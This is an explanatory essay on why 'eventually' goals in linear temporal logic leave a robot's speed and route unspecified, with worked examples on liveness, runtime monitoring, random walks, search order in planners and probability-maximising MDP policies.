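# Why "eventually" goals in temporal logic leave efficiency unspecified

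## What does a temporal-logic instruction tell a robot?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating what must be true over an infinite sequence of time steps. Computer scientists developed it to prove programs correct, and roboticists now use it to specify tasks precisely enough for software to plan from them. In LTL, the instruction "return to the charger" becomes F charger, pronounced "eventually charger". A robot satisfies this formula if it is at the charger at some step, however late. It can drive straight there or visit every room in the house first.

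### From programs to robots

Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic to computer science in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). He had in mind programs such as operating systems, which are supposed to run without stopping and so have no final output to check. He reduced their correctness to two main notions, invariance and eventuality. Invariance means that a property holds throughout the execution, while eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another will follow. A typical example of eventuality is an operating system that grants every request sooner or later.

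Earlier work had reasoned about such programs with an explicit clock. Pnueli thought the clock was too powerful for the purpose and left it out to see which properties of time the proofs needed. He treated whether a response comes within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds as a separate, quantitative question, which the paper did not address. His framework covers anything that evolves in discrete steps, and he mentions robot-driving programs once, in passing, as an example.

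*LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) noted growing interest in temporal logic as a language for robot motion. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) catalogued recurring missions, such as patrolling and avoidance, and provided a tool that turns structured English into formulas for a planner. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) translates free-form English with a classifier small enough to run on the robot. In its running example, "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", the instruction to visit street 5 becomes an "eventually" goal.

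### Traces and operators

LTL formulas describe traces, and traces consist of basic propositions (the literature calls them atomic). A basic proposition is a statement, such as "the robot is at the charger", that is either true or false at a given moment and does not break down into simpler statements. A trace is the record of which basic propositions hold at each step of one run. A robot that starts in the hall, looks into the kitchen and then parks at the charger might leave this trace:

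{hall}, {hall}, {kitchen}, {hall}, {charger}, {charger}, {charger}, …

Several propositions can hold at once. In the tutorial by Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, the charging station is in a corner of a lab with a wifi router, so a robot at the charger has the label {lab, charger, wifi}. Traces never end, so if a robot parks for good, its trace repeats the last entry forever.

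Authors differ on when a new entry begins. Tumova and her co-authors first define a trace that gains an entry only when some proposition changes its truth value, so a minute or an hour in the kitchen leaves the same trace. They also mention reading the labels at fixed intervals instead. The examples here use one entry per move, so the step number can serve as a measure of time.

Four operators turn basic propositions into statements about time:

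- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- G p ("always"): p holds at this step and every later one.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds at this step or some later one.
- p U q ("until"): q holds at this step or some later one, and p holds at every step before that.

Some papers write ◇ for F and □ for G. The usual logical symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ⇒ (if … then) build larger formulas from smaller ones.

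Until is the operator from which the definitions of F and G start. Let σ be a trace, and let "σ, i ⊨ p" mean that p holds at step i of σ. Then

σ, i ⊨ p U q if and only if there is a step j ≥ i with σ, j ⊨ q, and σ, k ⊨ p for every step k with i ≤ k < j.

F p is shorthand for true U p. Because the constant "true" holds at every step, the condition on the steps before j is always met, so F p holds at step i exactly when σ, j ⊨ p for some j ≥ i. G p is shorthand for ¬F¬p, which means that p holds at the current step and every later one. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0.

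In the trace above, charger first holds at step 4, so j = 4 is a witness for F charger. Because j may equal i, a robot already on the charger satisfies F charger without moving. Pnueli also counted the present as part of the future.

### Four household instructions

| Instruction | Formula | What makes it true |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the charger | F charger | The robot is at the charger at one step or more |
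| Keep going back to the charger | GF charger | From every step, a step at the charger lies now or ahead |
| Never go onto the stairs | G ¬stairs | No step has the robot on the stairs |
| Stay out of the kitchen until you have been to the charger | ¬kitchen U charger | The robot reaches the charger, and no earlier step has it in the kitchen |

The robot satisfies F charger by visiting the charger once, and it may leave at the next step. No finite number of steps at the charger satisfies GF charger, because G applies to the whole of F charger and so requires that, at every step of the run, the robot is at the charger then or later. A robot that docks and never leaves also satisfies GF charger, although "keep going back" suggests that the speaker expects it to do other things between visits.

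In the last row, the LTL formula is stricter than the English instruction. A robot that stays in the hall forever has arguably obeyed "stay out of the kitchen until you have been to the charger", but it has not satisfied the formula, because "until" in LTL requires the robot to reach the charger at some step. Logicians use a separate operator, weak until, when the charger visit is not required.

Longer tasks are mostly conjunctions of such pieces. The tutorial by Tumova and colleagues has a robot that must survey the kitchen periodically, go to the meeting room right after each kitchen visit, recharge periodically, stay within wifi range and avoid an epoxy floor:

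GF kitchen ∧ G(kitchen ⇒ X room) ∧ GF recharge ∧ G wifi ∧ ¬G epoxy

These formulas have to be read literally. The final part of the formula, as printed, means that the robot is not always on the epoxy, so a single step elsewhere satisfies it. The intended version was presumably G ¬epoxy, which means that the robot is never on the epoxy. A planner working from the printed version could send the robot across the epoxy and still satisfy the formula.

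The meaning of the operator X ("next") depends on when the trace gains an entry. If it gains one only when a label changes, X refers to the next distinct situation. If it gains one with every move, X refers to the next move, and the same formula then forbids the robot from spending two consecutive moves in the kitchen.

### What a planner receives and returns

Synthesis is the automatic construction of a plan or policy that satisfies a formula. The planner receives the formula and a model of the robot in its surroundings. In the simplest case, the model consists of a finite set of states, the available actions, the state each action leads to, a starting state, and the basic propositions that hold in each state. The planner returns a sequence of actions. Each action has exactly one result in such a model, so the sequence determines one path through the states and therefore one trace, which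 satisfies the formula.

A plan for an endless run can be described finitely, as an opening sequence followed by a loop that the robot repeats forever. For F charger, one such plan is "take this route to the charger, then stay." The planner searches for a plan in a graph that combines the map with the formula. If the graph contains none, no plan on that map can guarantee the task.

The guarantee applies to the model, so if someone leaves a box in the corridor and the map does not show it, the proof no longer covers the robot's actual run. Tumova and colleagues list the need for an accurate model among the main obstacles to using these methods outside the laboratory. The formula imposes a similar limit, because the planner cannot take into account anything the formula's writer wanted but left out of both the formula and the model.

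### When actions have uncertain results

A robot's action may have several possible results, because wheels slip and doors stick. If the modeller knows the probabilities of these results, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, and the probability of reaching each next state after an action. A fixed list of actions doesn't suit this model well, because the robot has to respond to where it ends up. The planner instead returns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Ding and colleagues' definition allows the rule to change from one time step to the next.

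Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines which run occurs, and each run's trace either satisfies the formula or does not. The probability that a run begins with a particular finite sequence of transitions is the product of those transitions' probabilities. These products determine the satisfaction probability, the probability that a run under the policy satisfies the formula. Ding and colleagues designed their planner to maximize it.

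In a two-state example, a robot is either in the hall or at the charger, which is behind a flap that sticks. The robot starts in the hall, where it can push the flap or wait. Pushing gets it to the charger with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it in the hall. Waiting leaves it in the hall. Once it reaches the charger, it stays there. The task is F charger, which means "eventually reach the charger."

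Under the policy "always push", the robot gets through within three pushes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. Lecture slides for PRISM, a tool for checking probabilistic models, give the same sum for getting heads within three coin tosses. The probability of getting through within n pushes is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows, so the satisfaction probability is 1. It is 0 under "always wait" and 1/2 under "push once, then wait for ever".

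A satisfaction probability of 1 is a slightly weaker guarantee than it sounds. Under "always push" there is still a run in which the flap sticks every time:

{hall}, {hall}, {hall}, {hall}, …

The model allows this run because every transition in it has positive probability, yet the run violates F charger. The probability that the first n pushes all fail is (1/2)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the whole run has probability 0. The policy therefore satisfies the formula with probability 1, or "almost surely", even though not every run satisfies it.

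Schön and colleagues work with systems in which each input has a single result, and describe controllers under which every trajectory satisfies the formula. Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*, look for policies that satisfy the formula with probability 1. These two standards agree when actions have only one result, because a policy then produces a single run from a given start.

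Requiring success on every possible run and measuring the probability of success can lead to different conclusions about the flap. Suppose the modeller knows that a push may fail but not how often. The planner then has to allow for the run in which every push fails, so no policy guarantees F charger ("eventually reach the charger"). The better standard depends on why pushes fail. If each push is like a coin toss, requiring success on every run rules out a task that a robot would complete if it kept pushing. If a child may be holding the flap shut, a probability calculated from coin tosses is of little use.

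How likely the flap is to open on each push doesn't affect the satisfaction probability, as long as the flap's probability of opening is strictly between 0 and 1. McIver and Morgan (2002) illustrate this with a two-state system that flips a coin and reaches heads with probability 1 whatever the coin's bias, as long as both sides can come up. For "always push", the satisfaction probability of F charger is 1 whether the flap opens on one push in two, which takes 2 pushes on average, or one push in a thousand, which takes 1,000.

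### The two-route house

One invented example will serve for comparing policies and, later, for testing changes to the formula. A robot stands in the living room, and its instruction is F charger. It can get to the charger in two ways:

- **Past the staircase:** 10 moves. The robot falls down the stairs with probability 0.01, a figure for the whole trip and not for each move. After a fall it stays at the bottom for good, and charger is false at every later step of its trace.
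- **Through the kitchen:** 40 moves, with no risk at all.

Every other move in the house works as intended. The robot may also stand still or roam the safe rooms indefinitely, and the model includes no battery that could run out. A robot that sets off at step 0 and does not fall reaches the charger at step 10 if it goes past the staircase and at step 40 if it goes through the kitchen.

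## Why does a wandering robot satisfy "eventually reach the charger"?

F charger requires only that the robot be at the charger at some step j, and it sets no limit on how large j can be. Suppose one robot in the two-route house drives past the staircase without falling and arrives at step 10. Another roams the safe rooms for 9,999,960 moves, returns to the living room, and then goes through the kitchen, arriving at step 10,000,000. At one move a second, that journey takes nearly 116 days. Both traces satisfy the formula, the first with witness j = 10 and the second with witness j = 10,000,000.

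A trace either satisfies an LTL formula or does not, so a robot that wanders before reaching the charger satisfies "eventually reach the charger" just as fully as one that drives straight there. The formula also does not restrict what the robot does on the way.

A robot that wanders and never reaches the charger violates F charger, but no observer can identify the step where it did so, as they could if it had broken a rule against going onto the stairs.

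### Safety and liveness

In 1977, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider made this distinction exact in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a property P as the set of infinite sequences of states, or runs, that meet the requirement. Let α be a finite sequence of states, β an infinite one, and αβ the sequence α followed by β.

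- P is a safety property if every run outside P begins with some finite α such that αβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if for every finite α there is some β such that αβ is in P.

G ¬stairs ("never go onto the stairs") is a safety property. If a run violates it, there is an earliest step on the stairs, and nothing the robot does later can undo that step. F p is a liveness property whenever p is something that can be true at all, and the proof takes two lines:

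A trace can begin with any finite sequence of steps α. If p holds at the next step, the trace satisfies F p regardless of what follows, because F p only requires p to hold at some step.

Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, gives the same argument for "eventually x = 3". He adds that this formula is not a safety property, because you would have to see the entire infinite run to know that x never equals 3. Alpern and Schneider describe liveness as the condition that "no partial execution is irremediable".

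Many instructions combine a safety property with a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of one of each, and "until" is one of their examples. The household instruction ¬kitchen U charger splits into "no step in the kitchen comes before the first step at the charger", which is safety, and F charger, which is liveness. An observer can catch the robot breaking the safety part but never the liveness part, because the robot could still reach the charger later.

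The definition of liveness allows any continuation that one can write down, including those no robot could carry out. For example, it allows a robot lying at the bottom of the stairs to be at the charger one step later, which is impossible in the two-route house. In *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, Lamport (2000) calls a system and a liveness requirement "machine closed" if every finite run the system can produce has a continuation that the system can also produce and that meets the requirement. Such a system can never, in his words, "paint itself into a corner". The two-route house fails this test for F charger because a robot at the bottom of the stairs can't get to the charger. If the owner puts a gate across the stairs, the house passes, and the robot can roam for any length of time and still be able to reach the charger.

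### What a monitor can report

Engineers often cannot prove a system correct in advance, so they check it while it runs, which is called runtime verification. After each step, a program called a monitor gives one of three verdicts. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) defines the verdict as "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if every possible continuation violates it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, includes a proof that no later observation changes a verdict of "true" or "false".

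A monitor for F charger starts at "inconclusive" and switches to "true" when the robot reaches the charger. If the monitor knows nothing about the house, it can never report "false", because any sequence of past moves could still be followed by a visit to the charger. After wandering for a year at one move a second without reaching the charger, the robot has made 31,536,000 moves, and the verdict is still "inconclusive" because the robot has not yet satisfied or violated its instruction.

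The four household formulas behave quite differently under a monitor:

| Formula | What produces "true" | What produces "false" |
|---|---|---|
| F charger | The first step at the charger | Nothing |
| G ¬stairs | Nothing | The first step on the stairs |
| ¬kitchen U charger | Reaching the charger with no earlier step in the kitchen | Entering the kitchen before reaching the charger |
| GF charger | Nothing | Nothing |

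The last row is the worst case. Whatever the robot has done so far, it might keep returning to the charger forever or never visit it again. The lecture notes call a stretch of observations "ugly" if no extension of it leads to a definite verdict, and every stretch is ugly for GF charger. *Time for Timed Monitorability* gives a similar example from computing, "every request is eventually granted", for which the monitor also never reaches a definite verdict.

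Giving the monitor a map helps a little. The lecture notes define verdicts relative to a known system, so a monitor with a map of the two-route house can report "false" for F charger when it detects the fall, since no run of that house leads from the bottom of the stairs to the charger. It still can't give a verdict while the robot roams the safe rooms.

Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, proposes a monitor that replaces hard verdicts with a probabilistic prediction and a confidence score. He writes that traditional monitors always stay inconclusive on liveness properties. This is true of GF charger but not of F charger, which is settled once the robot arrives. His monitor's guarantee is also an "eventually" property, since it promises that the prediction will eventually be correct and that the confidence will grow without bound from then on.

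Researchers also classify formulas by whether monitoring them is worthwhile. *Time for Timed Monitorability* calls a formula strongly monitorable if the observations so far can always be extended to reach a definite verdict. F charger meets this condition because a wandering robot could always drive to the charger. The paper also introduces stricter tests that limit the number of events before a definite verdict. F charger fails these whatever the limit, because the robot can always wander for longer.

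### How long a random walker takes

The robot that roamed for ten million moves had a plan, but a robot without one can also satisfy F charger. One example is a random walker, which at each step moves to a neighbouring cell chosen uniformly at random, regardless of where the charger is.

Put it in a corridor with cells numbered from 0 to 10. It starts at cell 0, the closed end, and the charger is at cell 10. From cell 0 it can only move to cell 1, and from every other cell before the charger it moves one way or the other with probability 1/2. Let hᵢ be the average number of moves it needs from cell i. Counting the next move and then averaging over where that move leads gives

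h₀ = 1 + h₁
hᵢ = 1 + ½hᵢ₋₁ + ½hᵢ₊₁ for i = 1, …, 9
h₁₀ = 0.

The difference dᵢ = hᵢ − hᵢ₊₁ is the average number of moves the walker needs to get from cell i to cell i + 1. The top equation gives d₀ = 1. Doubling the middle equation and rearranging it gives dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + 2. The ten advances therefore take 1, 3, 5, …, 19 moves on average, which add up to 10² = 100. A robot that drives straight to the charger needs 10 moves. In a corridor of length n, the walker needs n² moves on average and the direct robot needs n, so doubling the length quadruples the walker's average.

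A small room is kinder. Take a room of 3 × 3 cells in which the robot can move up, down, left or right, and put the robot in one corner and the charger in the opposite one. The cells fall into groups by their distance from the charger. The starting corner is 4 moves away, its two neighbours are 3 away, the centre and the two remaining corners are 2 away, and the two cells beside the charger are 1 away. All cells in a group have the same average, because their chances of moving nearer or farther are the same. If eₖ is the average from a cell k moves away, then

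e₄ = 1 + e₃
e₃ = 1 + ⅓e₄ + ⅔e₂
e₂ = 1 + ½e₃ + ½e₁
e₁ = 1 + ⅔e₂.

Substituting the top equation into the one below it gives e₃ = e₂ + 2. Substituting that and the expression for e₁ into the equation for e₂ gives e₂ = 5/2 + (5/6)e₂, so e₂ = 15. The other averages are then e₁ = 11, e₃ = 17 and e₄ = 18. The walker needs 18 moves on average, although 4 would be enough, and it needs 11 even from a cell beside the charger.

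Without walls, the average has no limit at all. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walker on an endless two-dimensional grid reaches any given cell with probability 1. Its expected number of moves is nevertheless infinite, and a corridor that is endless in both directions shows why. Suppose the charger is one cell to the right, and let m be the average number of moves needed to get there. With probability 1/2 the walker arrives on its next move. Otherwise it is two cells away and has to gain one cell twice, which takes 2m moves on average. So

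m = 1 + ½ · 2m = 1 + m,

and no finite number satisfies that equation. On the grid, a walker that is not yet at the charger is in the wrong column or the wrong row. To arrive, it must at least get to the right one, and its moves in that direction form exactly this kind of walk along a line. Its moves in the other direction only add to the total.

The wandering robot satisfies F charger with probability 1 in the corridor, in the room and on the endless grid, just as a robot that drives straight to the charger does. Every run that arrives takes a finite number of moves, but on the endless grid the average number is infinite because very long runs, although rare, are not rare enough to keep it finite.

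Random wandering can fail to meet even this lenient standard. On an infinite three-dimensional grid, a drone that starts one cell from its charger and moves at random has only about a 0.34 probability of ever reaching it.

### Probability 1 is not every run

The corridor also shows how a robot that wanders aimlessly can reach the charger with probability 1. The average from any cell is at most 100 moves, so at most half of the runs can take 200 moves or more. Otherwise, the average would be higher. A robot that has not arrived after 200 moves is still in some cell of the corridor, so the same reasoning applies again. The probability that it is still wandering therefore at least halves every 200 moves. This probability is below 1 in 1,000 after 2,000 moves, and it approaches 0 as the moves continue.

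Some possible runs never reach the charger, though. The walker could move back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever, just as the sticky flap could hold on every push. That run has probability 0, so the walker still satisfies F charger with probability 1, but it doesn't meet the stricter standard of satisfying it on every run.

On a finite map, the stricter standard does limit wandering. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi point out in *From Liveness to Promptness* that if a system can keep an observer waiting for more steps than it has states, it can keep the observer waiting forever. During the wait it must have passed through some state twice, and it could repeat that loop endlessly. The corridor has 11 cells, so if a random walker can spend more than 11 moves away from the charger, some other possible run never reaches it.

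This limit does not rule out a robot programmed to roam for ten million moves. That robot needs a counter to stop at the right time, and each value of the counter makes a separate state of the whole system. The system then has at least ten million states, which makes the limit too high to be useful.

### Gaps that keep growing

One might hope that asking for repeated visits would bring some regularity. But GF charger ("keep going back to the charger") again requires only that a further visit exists, not that it comes soon. Let a robot start at the charger and leave gaps of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 … moves between visits. It is then at the charger at steps

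0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, …,

that is, at step 2ⁿ − 1 for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For any step i, however large, some number of this form is at least i. So another visit always lies now or ahead, and the trace satisfies GF charger. The robot makes 20 visits in its first million moves. At one move a second, its 26th gap lasts more than a year, and the one after that is twice as long.

Kupferman and colleagues noticed the same freedom in a technical device they designed. They mark each step of a run with one of two colours and use a pair of GF formulas to require that both colours appear infinitely often. They observe that the formulas force each block of one colour to end but allow every block to be longer than the one before.

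A robot with finite memory and predictable moves cannot keep lengthening the gaps between its charger visits on a finite map. If a gap lasts longer than the number of combinations of position and memory, some combination repeats within it. The robot then repeats the same moves forever and never returns to the charger. So if such a robot satisfies GF charger, its gaps have a maximum length. That maximum can still be very large, because a single 32-bit counter has about 4.3 billion values, enough for a gap of 136 years at one move per second. A random walker can exceed any fixed limit without memory. In the closed corridor, it returns to the charger infinitely often with probability 1, but for any given number of moves, it eventually takes longer than that between visits.

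Computer scientists accepted this freedom knowingly. When several processes share a processor, a fairness condition is meant to keep any of them from being shut out. According to *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025), some people proposed that fairness should guarantee each process a fair share of processor time. The prevailing view was that fairness should require only that no process waits forever, without limiting how many program steps it might wait.

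### What "eventually" is good for

In the 2000 paper, Lamport called liveness properties "inherently problematic". He argued that it is meaningless to ask whether a real system satisfies one, because answering would take infinite observation and real systems do not run forever. People prove that a program terminates eventually, although they want it to terminate within 100 years. His objection to the question goes a little too far for F charger, since an observer who sees the robot arrive has the answer. It holds for a robot that has not arrived, and it holds for GF charger whatever the robot has done so far.

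Lamport still thinks liveness is worth proving. In the 2025 book, he says that it is useless in theory but useful in practice. Proving that a program will finish within a given time is hard. Proving that it will finish at all is easier, and a program that never finishes can't meet any time limit. Proving termination also requires understanding what the program must do before it can terminate, which helps in judging whether it will terminate soon enough.

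Alpern and Schneider note that liveness proofs rest on a well-foundedness argument, which uses a quantity that decreases as the run proceeds and cannot decrease forever. For a robot on the kitchen route, this quantity can be the number of moves remaining. It starts at 40 and falls by 1 with each move, so the proof also shows that the robot arrives after 40 moves. The same argument works for the robot that roams first, but the quantity starts at 10,000,000. Anyone writing out the proof would have to state that number, and would presumably ask why it is so large.

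Liveness requirements also catch a kind of mistake that safety requirements miss. Lamport observes that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. A robot that never leaves the living room obeys "never go onto the stairs", and so does a robot that can't move because of a software error. Both fail the specification once F charger is added.

The person who writes the formula often does not know how fast the robot will be, how long a move takes, or how finely the trace will divide time. F charger does not depend on any of this. Repeating every entry in a trace twice, or a thousand times, does not change whether the trace contains the charger. Lamport's 2019 note calls such properties stuttering insensitive, and his specification language TLA+ allows no others. The same formula therefore works for a fast robot and a slow one, and the owner can replace the motors without changing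 it. But a formula that stays true however much the trace is stretched also stays true when the robot stretches it by wandering.

Kupferman and colleagues report that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some number of steps" and leave the number open. One reason is that the right number may depend on a system that does not exist yet or that will change. Another is that a very large number can make the automaton that represents the formula very large too. On this view, F charger stands in for a requirement that nobody can state yet, and a person will check later that the actual delay is acceptable.

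The defence works best when someone does check. Lamport concedes that a model checker, a program that automatically tests a system against a formula, does not provide the understanding that comes from writing a proof. Synthesis automates more, because the software also produces the behaviour. A planner can return a policy guaranteed to satisfy F charger, and the robot can set off before anyone has asked how many moves the policy takes.

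## If the formula does not say when, what decides it?

A robot that plans from F charger ("eventually reach the charger") may well drive straight there, but the formula doesn't favor a direct route over a longer one. Many plans satisfy it, and the planner's search procedure determines which one the robot gets.

### From formula to route

The standard method for LTL comes from model checking and has four steps, which Tumova and colleagues set out in their tutorial. We can try it on the two-route house with the gate across the stairs, so that the robot cannot fall and every action has one result. Without the other rooms, the house has 50 cells: one for the living room, 9 past the staircase, 39 through the kitchen, and one for the charger.

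1. The planner translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads a trace entry by entry and changes state as it reads. It accepts the trace if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. For F charger, two states are enough. The automaton starts in "waiting", moves to "done" when it reads an entry that contains charger, and stays in "done" whatever it reads afterwards. Only "done" is accepting.
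2. The planner combines the automaton with the map. Each state of the combined graph, the product automaton, pairs a cell with an automaton state, which makes 50 × 2 = 100 pairs. Each step in this graph is a move the robot can make, together with the automaton's response to it. A route through the charger crosses from the "waiting" half of the graph to the "done" half, and no route crosses back.
3. The planner searches the graph for a lasso, a finite path from the start followed by a cycle that contains an accepting state.
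4. It drops the automaton states from the lasso and keeps the robot's actions.

For F charger, the cycle hardly matters because every state in the "done" half is accepting, so the robot can park or tour the house for ever. The path before the cycle determines when the robot reaches the charger, and the third step allows any path that gets there. In the gated house, one lasso goes through the staircase cells and another goes through the kitchen, and both satisfy the formula.

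Longer tasks leave the same choice open several times. In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots*, Fainekos, Girard and colleagues have a robot visit three areas in order, then return to its starting area and stay there. Their formula uses nested "eventually" operators, one for each area to visit, and none of them limits how long the robot may take to reach its next area.

### The order of the search

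Breadth-first search examines every state one move from the start, then every state two moves away, and so on. In the gated house it reaches the charger at distance 10, past the staircase. No shorter path exists, because the search would have found it earlier.

Depth-first search follows one path until it runs out of new states, then backs up. If the program lists the kitchen door before the staircase door, the search goes through the kitchen and finds the charger after 40 moves. Both plans satisfy F charger, and a proof that the planner is correct applies to both.

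Even the order in which a program lists the four directions can matter. Suppose the robot is again in the bottom left corner of the 3 × 3 room and the charger is in the top right. A depth-first search that tries up, right, down and left, in that order, goes up the left side and along the top, which takes 4 moves. If the order is up, down, right, left, the search goes up the first column, down the second and up the third, passing through all nine cells in 8 moves. In a room of 99 × 99 cells, the first order gives 196 moves and the second gives 9,800.

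Depth-first search at least rules out the tour of ten million moves, because it never repeats a state on its current path, and with 100 states such a path has at most 99 moves. The robot that roamed for 116 days needed a counter to keep track of its moves, and neither the map nor the automaton contains one.

Model checkers can also serve as planners. If a user asks one to verify that no run ever reaches the charger, the counterexample is a route to it. The model checker Spin looks for counterexamples with nested depth-first search, which Gaiser and Schwoon (2009) compare with other algorithms in *Comparison of Algorithms for Checking Emptiness on Büchi Automata*. A first search explores the graph, and whenever it backs out of an accepting state, a second search looks for a cycle through that state. The first search backs out of the deepest states first, so the method "prefers long counterexamples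 over shorter ones". With F charger, the basic version would continue past the charger until it found no new cell, and only then look for a cycle, so the robot would keep travelling needlessly after arriving.

Gaiser and Schwoon compare the algorithms by running time and memory, and their best one is about 33% faster on average than Spin's. Those measures suit people looking for bugs, because a long counterexample still exposes the bug, but a robot that uses the counterexample as its plan has to drive the whole route.

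Breadth-first search does not fully solve the problem either, because it counts steps in the graph, which may not match distances in the house. Tumova and colleagues describe building the map with one state for each labelled region, however large. Suppose the staircase route crosses a hall and a landing, while the kitchen route crosses only the kitchen. With one state per room, the kitchen route takes two steps and the staircase route three, so breadth-first search returns the kitchen route, even though it takes 40 moves.

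### Three kinds of planning problem

Tumova and colleagues distinguish three problems that a planner might solve.

- Feasibility: find a behaviour that guarantees the formula. The planner above solves this one, and 10 moves and 40 moves are equally good answers to it.
- Constrained optimisation: guarantee the formula and also optimise something else, such as time or energy. In an MDP, *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) keeps only the policies with the highest probability of arrival and then minimises the expected number of moves on the runs that arrive.
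- Optimal satisfaction: maximise the degree to which the behaviour satisfies the formula. This helps when no behaviour can satisfy it completely.

The usual measure of how well a run satisfies a goal does not favour the quicker robot. This measure, spatial robustness, comes from signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for continuous quantities such as distance. Suppose the goal is "eventually within half a metre of the charger". The robot's score at each moment is 0.5 minus its distance from the charger in metres, and the spatial robustness of the whole run is the highest of these scores. A robot therefore gets 0.5 whether it parks on the charger after ten seconds or after 116 days.

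The tutorial also mentions temporal robustness, which measures how well a run tolerates delays and advances. F charger has no time limit, so no delay can make it false, and this measure would not penalise a delay.

### When every action looks optimal

Planners for an MDP commonly maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) sets the same target for an agent that does not know the transition probabilities and has to learn by trial and error. It defines an optimal policy as one with the highest satisfaction probability from every state, and it evaluates the learned policy by using PRISM to compute that probability. Neither the target nor the evaluation takes arrival time into account.

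For F charger, let V(s) be the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching the charger from state s. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the equation that V satisfies:

V(s) = 1 if s is the charger, and otherwise
V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summed over the next states s′.

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The second line means that a state has the same value as its best action, and an action has the average value of the states it can lead to.

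The robot in the 11-cell corridor can now choose its direction. It can move right from every cell before the charger at cell 10, and it can also move left from each of those except cell 0. Every move succeeds. The robot can reach the charger from anywhere, so V = 1 in all eleven cells. At cell 4, moving left or right leads to a cell with value 1, so by the equation both moves are optimal. The robot could use the minimum number of moves remaining to choose a direction, since it falls steadily from 10 at cell 0 to 0 at the charger, but it can't use V, which is the same in every cell.

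A policy can therefore take an optimal action at every step and still never reach the goal. Suppose the policy goes left from cell 1 and right from every other cell. Starting at cell 0, the robot moves back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever. Each of its actions has the highest possible value, 1, but its probability of reaching the goal is 0.

Random tie-breaking helps only if the robot keeps doing it. The robot has a choice in cells 1 to 9. If the programmer flips a coin once for each of these cells and fixes the results in the policy, the robot gets from cell 0 to the charger only if all nine flips come up "right", a 1 in 512 chance. If the robot flips a new coin at every visit, it becomes the random walker and arrives after 100 moves on average.

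An optimal policy exists, since "always go right" is one. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* states the general result that in a finite MDP, some policy achieves the maximum from every state without using memory or randomness. But the values in V are not enough to identify such a policy.

### End components

The trap comes from an end component, which is a set of states together with some of the actions available in each. If the robot uses only these actions, it can get from any state in the set to any other, but it never leaves the set. In the corridor, cells 0 to 9 form an end component with every move except the one from cell 9 to the charger.

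End components also cause trouble for the equation itself, because they can give it many solutions. Suppose a robot can go back and forth between a hall and a landing. On the landing it can also try to jump a gap, which gets it to the charger with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it stuck for good. The highest probability of arriving is plainly 1/2 from either place. The equations are

V(hall) = V(landing)
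V(landing) = max(V(hall), 1/2).

Setting both values to 0.9 satisfies the equations. The hall gets 0.9 because the landing has it, and vice versa. Any shared value from 1/2 to 1 works the same way. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) characterises the true values as the smallest solution.

A planner can find the smallest solution by starting with 1 at the charger and 0 everywhere else, then applying the equation repeatedly. After n rounds, the number at each cell is the highest probability of arriving within n moves. In the corridor, cells 7, 8 and 9 have the value 1 after three rounds, and the cells to their left still have 0. If the planner records an action only when it raises a cell's value, it records "right" at cell 9 in the first round, at cell 8 in the second, and so on. It never replaces "right" with "left", because moving left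 never raises a value. The resulting policy reaches the charger in the fewest possible moves because it uses the order in which the values rose, which the final values do not show.

Another remedy removes the end components before solving. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) describes replacing each maximal end component, one not contained in any larger one, with a single state that keeps only the transitions leading out. The hall and landing become one state whose only exit is the jump, so its value has to be 1/2. If a component has no exit, *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) describes merging it into the failure state, which gives it the value 0. According to *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a graph algorithm can do the collapsing in less than quadratic time.

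Collapsing prevents the planner from treating endless shuttling as progress, but it also removes information about distance, because ten cells of the corridor become one state with one exit. When the planner turns its solution back into a policy, it has to bring the robot to cell 9 with probability 1, and any way of doing so preserves the maximum. The robot could wander at random until it reaches cell 9 and then move right. This policy takes 81 + 1 = 82 moves on average from cell 0 and is still optimal.

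### A safer route at any price

A planner that maximises satisfaction probability doesn't need a tie-breaker when two policies have different probabilities of satisfying the formula. Without the gate on the stairs in the two-route house, the staircase route reaches the charger with probability 0.99 and the kitchen route with probability 1, so the planner sends the robot through the kitchen. The robot takes 30 extra moves to avoid a 1% risk of a fall. Many owners would probably agree with that choice.

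If the kitchen route took 40,000 moves, more than 11 hours at one move a second, the probabilities would still be 1 and 0.99, and the planner would still choose the kitchen. It would do the same if the risk on the stairs were one in a billion. The objective doesn't specify how much delay a gain in probability is worth, so the smallest gain outweighs any delay.

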